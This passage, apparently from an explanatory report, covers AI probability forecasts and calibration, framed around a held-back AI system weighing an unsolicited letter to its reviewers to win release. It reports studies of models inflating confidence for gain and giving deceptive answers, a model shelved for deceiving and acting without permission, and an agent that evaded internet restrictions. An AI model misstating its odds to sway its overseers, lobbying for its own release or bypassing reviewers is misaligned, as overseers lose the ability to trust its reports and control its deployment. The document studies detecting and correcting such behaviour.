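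If she reports this truthfully, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she had nothing to correct in the wind forecast. If she instead claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and her correction to the solar forecast earns her 2/9 of a point on average. The company then has a 33% chance of profit instead of 40%, and her false claim about wind is never tested.

Othman and Sandholm first noticed the problem in 2010. They proved that if the decision maker always follows a fixed rule, such as taking the plan with the best forecast, no way of scoring a single expert makes accurate reporting the expert's only best policy. They also described a way around this, which Chen and colleagues later extended. The decision maker asks the expert to recommend a plan, without asking for probabilities, and ties the reward to how well things turn out for the decision maker.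 For example, an adviser that earns a dollar if the chosen repair works will recommend the repair it thinks most likely to work.

The decision maker learns very little from a recommendation alone. The system could recommend repair A over repair B if their chances of success were 60% and 40%, or if they were 6% and 4%. The reward must also match what the decision maker wants. The reviewers presumably want a sound decision, so rewarding the system for an early release would give it the wrong aim.

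Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker who wants honest probabilities for every plan generally has to choose at random, giving each plan some chance of being picked, and divide the score by the chosen plan's chance. Suppose the developer has a 90% chance of answering the reviewers' questions and a 10% chance of sending the letter. If the letter is chosen, the developer multiplies the score for the letter forecast by ten. A score that counts ten times as much but occurs a tenth of the time has the same expected weight as one that always counts. The expert therefore does best by being accurate about both plans and gains nothing by trying to influence the choice.

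If the true chances of release are 85% and 78%, this random choice lowers the overall chance by only 0.7 points. But if the second plan has a 20% chance, the loss is 6.5 points, and if that plan could do lasting harm, no sensible developer would choose it at random. Choosing the worse plan less often reduces the loss but makes the scores more erratic. If it is chosen with a probability of 1%, its score is multiplied by 100, so a single case can dominate a long record. The developer must also carry out the worse plan when it is selected, or at least the expert must believe that the developer will.

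Random choice also provides the fair comparison needed to estimate whether a letter has any effect. But Chen and colleagues assume that the expert cares only about its score and has no preference between the plans.

### When the number is also an argument

The system could prefer to be released without having feelings about it, if its training or instructions reward it for getting released. Its 78% is then both a forecast and an argument for release, made to the people who decide.

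*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) analyses a company that asks a division head how likely a new product is to sell well. The company will develop the product only if the forecast is high enough, and development would increase the division head's influence. Suppose she believes the chance is 55% and the company requires 70%. Reporting 70% worsens her expected Brier score by (0.70 − 0.55)² = 0.0225. If the project is worth more to her than this penalty, measured on the same scale, she gains by exaggerating. A small exaggeration worsens the expected score very little, so a modest interest in the decision can outweigh the reward for honesty.

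Boutilier proposes subtracting from the expert's reward whatever she gains from the decision her forecast leads to, which leaves her with the incentives of an ordinary proper score. The decision maker has to know how much she gains. If it knows this only roughly, Boutilier can limit how far she will misreport but can't rule it out. He also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event she forecasts. Neither condition holds for the held-back system, because nobody can say what release is worth to it and its letter is meant to affect release.

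*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether language models shift their stated confidence when it affects what others do. It studies an agent that earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task, whether or not it succeeds. The agent knows its true chance of success on each task and states either high or low confidence. The user then does the task herself or delegates it, and a failure may make her less willing to delegate next time.

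The researchers prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in a two-round version, meaning that at least one side could gain by changing its behaviour. If the user believed that the agent was honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation.

They then gave the agent's role to a language model and told it its true chance of success, so poor self-knowledge can't explain any overconfidence in its claims. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the agent's patience, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It almost never understated its chances, claiming high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete.

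The model's exaggeration followed the incentives. The researchers also asked it how much it expected to earn from each report, and when the two amounts differed, it chose the report it expected to earn more from 95% of the time. It exaggerated less than was optimal under the theory, apparently because it underestimated the user's trust. When she was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average.

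In a second test, the model had to judge its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions. Outside the game its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy 73%, an overconfidence of 9.6 points. Inside the game the gap doubled to 19.2 points. The confidence ratings also became less informative:

| | Outside the game | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (points) | 9.6 | 19.2 |
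| Confidence on correct answers minus confidence on incorrect answers (points) | 28.5 | 13.9 |
| Accuracy when stated confidence was 90% or more (%) | 86.8 | 74.0 |

The second row matters most to a user because she could correct for a constant exaggeration, but she couldn't correct numbers that no longer separate strong answers from weak ones. Arghal and colleagues calculate that the behaviour in the first test would remove 68% of the benefit of delegation for a user who takes the reports at face value. A user who knew exactly how the agent reports would still suffer about 71% of that loss. These figures come from a mathematical model of a user, and no people took part.

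The study is good evidence that, when it stands to gain, a language model can misstate odds that it could report accurately. It tested only one model, in a game where the prompt stated what the model could earn. It therefore doesn't show how often models do this without such a prompt, or that any real system favours its own release.

### Telling error from misreporting

An AI's stated probability of success can be inflated for different reasons. In an honest error, the system reports its best estimate, which is wrong, perhaps because it lacked facts or because choosing the action with the highest estimate favors overestimates. In learned optimism, training has given it a habit of stating high numbers to any audience. In deliberate misreporting, it states a number higher than its own estimate in order to influence others.

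A developer could separate them by changing only what the prompt tells the AI about how the number will be used. The developer could tell the AI in one version that the reviewers will see the number before they decide, in another that nobody will see it until afterwards, and in a third that the reviewers will treat a high number as a reason to refuse, for instance because they distrust confident systems.

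| Observation | Honest error | Learned optimism | Deliberate misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will see the number before the decision | No change | No change | Number falls |
| A high number will count against release | No change | No change | Number falls, perhaps below the private one |
| Many forecasts in which the system has no stake | Too high on some kinds of question, too low on others | Too high on most kinds | No consistent tilt |

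If estimates are inflated only for plans the system chose itself, selection is the likely cause. Comparing a model with the version from before post-training can help identify learned optimism, since post-training changes how models rate success.

A system that states a lower probability in private than to the people deciding may not be trying to mislead them. Training might have taught it to sound surer whenever it addresses someone who is about to decide. The case for deliberate misreporting is much stronger if the tester knows what estimate the system had. For example, the tester could state in the prompt that reviewers agreed to 11 of 20 similar requests and that nothing else distinguishes this one. If the system then gives 55% in private and 78% to the reviewers, ignorance of the odds can't explain the difference.

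When the true odds are unknown, asking a fresh copy of the model may help. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) asked models how likely each of their answers was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. When the researchers told the models to give false answers, the correctness ratings fell much further than the defensibility ratings. The correctness ratings generally stayed low when the same model saw the answer in a new conversation, without the instruction to answer falsely.

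Low correctness ratings also helped to identify deceptive answers that the model gave without being told to deceive, in scenarios that put it under pressure or gave it conflicting motives. The AUROC was as high as 0.89 for these answers, and 0.99 for deception on instruction. But readers shown two deceptive answers said nearly four times in five that they would rather follow the one the model had rated easier to defend.

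This method can miss optimism that a model learned in training. Asad and colleagues also tested models trained to answer factual questions wrongly whenever a message contained an irrelevant cue, such as an informal greeting. Some of these models rated their false answers as very likely to be correct. A fresh copy of an optimistic model could likewise repeat the inflated 78%, so agreement between copies suggests only that the original conversation didn't cause the inflation, not that the number is right. The ratings also don't prove what a model believes.

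Stated probabilities vary from run to run, so comparing one private answer with one public answer is not enough. If the answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, about 16 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point shift at the usual 5% significance level. Finding no shift is weaker evidence than finding one, because a system that detects signs that reviewers will see the private number has an incentive to give the same answer in both versions.

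## Correcting a stated probability and deciding with it

A developer can recalibrate a system's stated probabilities without knowing why they are wrong. Recalibration requires a record of past forecasts and their outcomes, and a formula that turns each stated probability into the success rate that usually went with it.

### Fitting a curve to past forecasts

Platt scaling, one of the standard methods, works on log-odds. If an event has probability *p*, its odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 78% has odds of 3.55 and log-odds of 1.27, while 50% has log-odds of 0. The correction is a straight line:

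corrected log-odds = *a* × stated log-odds + *b*.

Software picks the slope *a* and the intercept *b* that would have given the past forecasts the best logarithmic score. Suppose it finds a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −0.5, though a real system's values could be very different. A stated 78% has log-odds of 1.27, so the corrected log-odds are 0.5 × 1.27 − 0.5 = 0.13, which converts back to a probability of 1 / (1 + *e*^−0.13), or about 53%.

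Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks, divides the log-odds by its only coefficient, the temperature *T*. If *T* is above 1, every forecast moves towards 50%.

| Stated probability (%) | Platt scaling, slope 0.5 and intercept −0.5 (%) | Temperature scaling, *T* = 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 25 |
| 50 | 38 | 50 |
| 78 | 53 | 65 |
| 90 | 65 | 75 |
| 99 | 86 | 91 |

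Temperature scaling never moves a forecast across 50%. If a system forecasts a 78% chance of success on every task and succeeds on 35% of them, temperature scaling can lower the forecast to 50% at best, but Platt scaling can lower it to 35%.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of success. Suppose a system made 20 forecasts each of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the success rates were 40%, 60%, 40% and 70%. The success rate was lower for the 80% forecasts than for the 70% forecasts, so the method merges those two groups, which succeeded on 20 of 40 tasks. The corrected forecasts are 40%, 50%, 50% and 70%. The method can follow bends that a Platt curve would miss, but it needs more data because each corrected forecast depends on the few cases near it.

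All three methods need cases with known outcomes that resemble the future ones, and someone should test the fitted curve on cases left out of the fitting. Platt scaling also needs forecasts that vary. If every forecast has been 78%, the data can't separate the slope from the intercept, and the developer can estimate only the success rate at 78%. With 53 successes in 100 such cases, the 95% interval would still run from about 43% to 62%. Forecasts of exactly 100%, which some models give often, have infinite log-odds, so the developer has to replace them with a value such as 99% before fitting.

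Recalibration can't help anyone tell which of two plans with the same stated probability will fail. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope keep the forecasts in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression can make different forecasts equal but can't reverse their order. This is why Platt scaling could almost eliminate the calibration error in GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates for software repairs and still leave them of little use for finding bad repairs.

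Even on simple factual questions, a model that discriminates poorly between its correct and incorrect answers has to withhold many correct ones to reduce its error rate. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that AUROCs on such questions typically lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring the error rate down to 5%.

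A fitted curve can also go out of date. After a model is updated, the same stated probability may correspond to a different success rate. A system with a stake in the decision could also raise its forecasts to offset a correction it has information about.

### Why a curve fitted to code won't fit release decisions

Suppose the invented coefficients came from programming tasks, half of which the system completed. They describe how the system's stated probabilities relate to success on those tasks. On release decisions, the system might succeed more or less often, and its forecasts might be more or less informative.

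If the success rate were the only difference, someone could adjust the intercept. For example, if comparable appeals for release succeed 20% of the time, the intercept falls by 1.39, the difference between the log-odds of 50% and 20%. The corrected log-odds for a stated 78% then fall from 0.13 to −1.25, a probability of 22%.

The slope may be wrong too. If the system's forecasts about its reviewers contain no information, the right slope is zero, and every forecast should become the base rate of 20%. The programming record can't show which of these corrections is right, because it contains no release decisions. Its tasks were also assigned, whereas the system chose its letter from several plans, and that choice calls for additional shrinkage.

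### Using the record of the whole attempt

A forecast can draw on more than the number the agent states. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes a method developed at Salesforce that predicts success from 48 measurements of an agent's whole run. The measurements are based on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Some track how those probabilities change from step to step or fluctuate within a step, and others describe the first and last steps or the length of the run. The method multiplies each measurement by a fitted weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability, so it resembles Platt scaling with 48 inputs instead of one. A reduced version drops the measurements that contribute little.

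The researchers tested it on eight sets of questions and tasks. The table gives the reduced version's results on three of them: SimpleQA (factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and HLE, or Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions).

| | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| ECE, last-step token probabilities with temperature scaling | 0.071 | 0.139 | 0.436 |
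| ECE, whole run | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| AUROC, last-step token probabilities with temperature scaling | 0.698 | 0.610 | 0.628 |
| AUROC, whole run | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

On GPQA the method improved discrimination as well as calibration. The HLE result is less impressive than its ECE suggests, because the AUROC hardly rose. The method's Brier score on HLE was 0.090, which is what a constant forecast of 10% would score if the agents succeeded on 10% of the questions. The method probably learned mainly that success was rare. A low success rate would also explain why temperature scaling did badly on HLE, since it can't bring a high forecast below 50%.

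Zhang and colleagues also fitted the method on SimpleQA and applied it unchanged to other sets of questions. On HotpotQA, which also consists of factual questions, it worked slightly better than a version fitted on HotpotQA itself, with an ECE of 0.070 against 0.082. On GPQA, its ECE was 0.304, about three times that of a version fitted on GPQA.

The worst transfer was from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, to HLE. The ECE was 0.504, compared with 0.031 when the correction was fitted directly on HLE. The AUROC was the same to within 0.001, so the ranking carried over even though the percentages didn't. The researchers attribute this to differences in how agents reason on the two sets. A simpler explanation is that agents succeed far more often on MMLU-Pro, and the fitted formula's probabilities still reflected that success rate. Either way, there is now evidence as well as theory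 against applying a correction fitted on code to release decisions.

Fitting on more varied data helped somewhat. On GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools, a version fitted on seven datasets had an ECE of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a version fitted on GAIA itself. But its Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time.

The method needs access to token probabilities, and the tests used older models such as GPT-4.1. The method might still detect uncertainty in the held-back system's output as it drafted its letter, but it does not measure what the reviewers think.

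### Starting without a track record

If a system has no record of similar forecasts, a forecaster can start from the base rate in a reference class and adjust it. For the 78% claim, a natural reference class is AI models whose own conduct affected their release, but the public record for 2026 contains few of them.

The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI dropped the release after internal testing. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Reuters got no immediate reply from OpenAI, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After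 It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision the same day.

Two other cases arose before the release stage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that some staff were using internally. The model failed in ways that existing tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access. It restored limited access after building new tests, adding monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions and giving users more control. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carried the Journal's story, reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent got round internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

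In all three cases the model's conduct caused delays, but three cases are too few to establish a base rate. They also all come from one developer, and the list favours publicised failures, because a model that behaves well and comes out on schedule rarely makes the news for its conduct. A system that reported its own mistakes and helped reviewers reproduce them might shorten the review, but none of these cases tests that.

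The cases are more useful for judging which actions might backfire. If the held-back system writes to reviewers without permission, it does something close to what counted against GPT-6.1 Astra, and the letter could become a reason for delay. Answering questions the reviewers have asked is much less likely to backfire.

The developer's own files may contain a better reference class, since they include the uneventful releases. Suppose 8 of 20 comparable models came out within 90 days of being held back, a base rate of 40%. The system's 78% forecast can then count as evidence for adjusting that rate. If the system gives forecasts that high before 60% of releases and 45% of refusals, a high forecast multiplies the odds of release by 60/45, or 1.33. This raises the odds from 0.67 to 0.89, a probability of 47%. Without a record of the system's past forecasts, nobody knows those two percentages,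 and it is sensible to stay close to 40%.

People may disagree about which reference class to use, and therefore about the base rate. With the same evidence, base rates of 20%, 40% and 60% lead to estimates of 25%, 47% and 67%. If all three estimates lead to the same decision, people don't have to settle the disagreement.

### From a probability to a decision

Whether 78% is high enough depends on what success would gain and failure would cost. Suppose success gains one unit, a backfire costs three, and doing nothing gains and costs nothing. With a chance of success *p*, the expected value of acting is

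*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3,

which is positive only if *p* is above 75%. At 78%, acting is worth 0.12 units on average. At 53%, it loses 0.88 units, so the invented correction reverses the decision. In general, if a backfire costs *c* times what success gains, the threshold is *c* / (1 + *c*).

This assumes that every failure is a backfire. If the letter has a 53% chance of success, a 12% chance of backfiring and a 35% chance of changing nothing, acting is worth 0.53 − 3 × 0.12 = 0.17 units. The system therefore has to estimate the chance of a backfire separately.

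The calculation also counts releases that would have happened anyway as benefits of the letter. In the earlier example, the chance of release was 78% with the letter and 74% without it. If a refusal does harm only when the letter has annoyed the reviewers, silence is worth 0.74 units and the letter only 0.12. The letter would be better only if 4*p* − 3 were above 0.74, which requires a chance of release above 93.5%. If a refusal does three units of harm whether or not the system writes, the letter is better by 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 units. So the decision depends on how much harm the letter itself can do, which the 78% doesn't measure.

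Asking the reviewers first whether a letter would help may be better than either writing it straight away or doing nothing. In the simple case where doing nothing is worth zero, if the reviewers' answer were always right, the system would write only when the letter was going to succeed. With a 78% chance of success, asking first is worth 0.78 units, compared with 0.12 for writing straight away. Even someone who fully trusts the 78% should therefore ask, unless the drawbacks of asking outweigh that gain of 0.66 units.

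An imperfect answer can still be worth having. If it is right 80% of the time whether the letter would succeed or fail, then writing only after a "yes" is worth

0.78 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.22 × 0.2 = 0.49 units.

With a 53% chance of success, the same policy is worth 0.14 units, even though writing without asking would lose 0.88. Waiting works the same way if it brings new information and the letter can still be sent later, but the drawback is the delay.

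This arithmetic doesn't settle who may decide. The 75% threshold comes from a judgement that a backfire is three times as bad as success is good. Reviewers who think it is nine times as bad need 90%. In the job-offer experiment, models could reasonably apply their own thresholds because only their own earnings were at stake. If a system estimates its chances, weighs the harm of a backfire against the benefit of success and then acts on the result, nobody is in a position to catch its mistakes.

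For software repairs that are easy to undo, a developer can set a threshold in advance and let the agent proceed. Requiring permission for everything has a drawback. Jain told the Journal, in the story Mint carried, that developers have to balance staying within scope against laziness when a task runs into friction. Release decisions belong to the reviewers, though, and even a well-founded 95% estimate wouldn't entitle the system to bypass them. It could give them its forecast and reasons and let them decide whether they want a letter.

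### How people read an AI's confidence

Decision-makers also have to interpret the system's confidence, and they are easily misled by its explanations. In the main experiments of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' usual explanations, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. People's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities.

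Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell which were right. Wording such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When the researchers kept only the judgements where the wording matched the model's token probability, people's confidence was better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, people's own answers became no more accurate, because most of them didn't know enough about the subject to replace an answer they doubted.

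Participants never saw a percentage, so the study doesn't show how reviewers would react to "78%". It does give reviewers a reason to be careful if the number comes with three pages of argument.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested numbers directly. They asked 272 people to judge from census data whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. Most participants saw the prediction of an AI that was right on 80% of the cases, and some also saw information about its reliability:

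| What participants saw | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0 |
| The prediction only | 79.0 |
| The prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6 |
| The prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar cases, with its overall accuracy | 81.5 |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in that case | 82.5 |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. Knowing the overall accuracy didn't help significantly, probably because it doesn't show which predictions to doubt. The advantage of similar cases over overall accuracy is less certain than it looks in the table, because the 1.9-point difference is about the size of its standard error and the study didn't test it separately.

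The numbers could also mislead people. The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases, and the researchers chose four of these so that its confidence and its accuracy on similar cases were both high. In those four cases, the odds of following the AI's mistake were 2.8 times as high for people who saw its confidence as for people who saw only its prediction, and 1.9 times as high for people who saw its accuracy on similar cases. When the numbers were low, both groups were less likely to follow a mistake. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article by the same group, says that accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support this. Showing people that accuracy may have done less harm than showing them the AI's confidence, but the difference wasn't significant, and people followed those mistakes less often when they saw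 neither number.

Telling reviewers that the held-back system is right 80% of the time would therefore help them little. They need to know how its forecasts about people's decisions turned out, or that it has made no such forecasts.

### The cost of discounting every number

Subtracting a fixed amount, say 25 points, from every AI forecast as a precaution throws away information and penalises systems that are too cautious. A correction fitted to the system's record avoids this because it can raise forecasts as well as lower them. Suppose a system's 70% forecasts come true 85% of the time. Suppose also that a successful plan gains the user 1 unit and a failed one loses 3, so a plan is worth accepting only if its chance of success is above 75%. A user who subtracts 25 points rejects all the plans forecast at 70%, and so does one who takes the forecasts at face value. A user who has fitted a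 correction reads 70% as 85%, accepts the plans and gains, on average, 0.85 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.40 units on each.

Experiments on advice also show that an AI's confidence can be worth taking into account. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people received advice from one of five AIs. Four of the AIs were each right on 66% of the questions but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Of these four, the AI with the least informative confidence left people with an average accuracy of 67% after advice, and the AI with the most informative confidence left them with 78%. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, but the overall trend was strong.

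Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew. Reviewers could make the same mistake with the 78% claim. If the system based its forecast on test results that the reviewers have already read, they would count those results twice by treating the forecast as independent evidence.

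The objection is weaker when the system has no track record, because nobody can tell how much information the number contains. Moving 78% most of the way to the base rate then reflects that ignorance, not an assumption that the system is overconfident. The reviewers can still look at how the system ranks its plans and give its forecasts more weight as results come in.

A permanent flat discount would also reward exaggeration. If reviewers always subtract 25 points, they will treat an honest report of 80% as 55%, but the same estimate inflated to 99% as 74%. If a developer trained its systems on which plans reviewers approved, the systems would learn to inflate their estimates.
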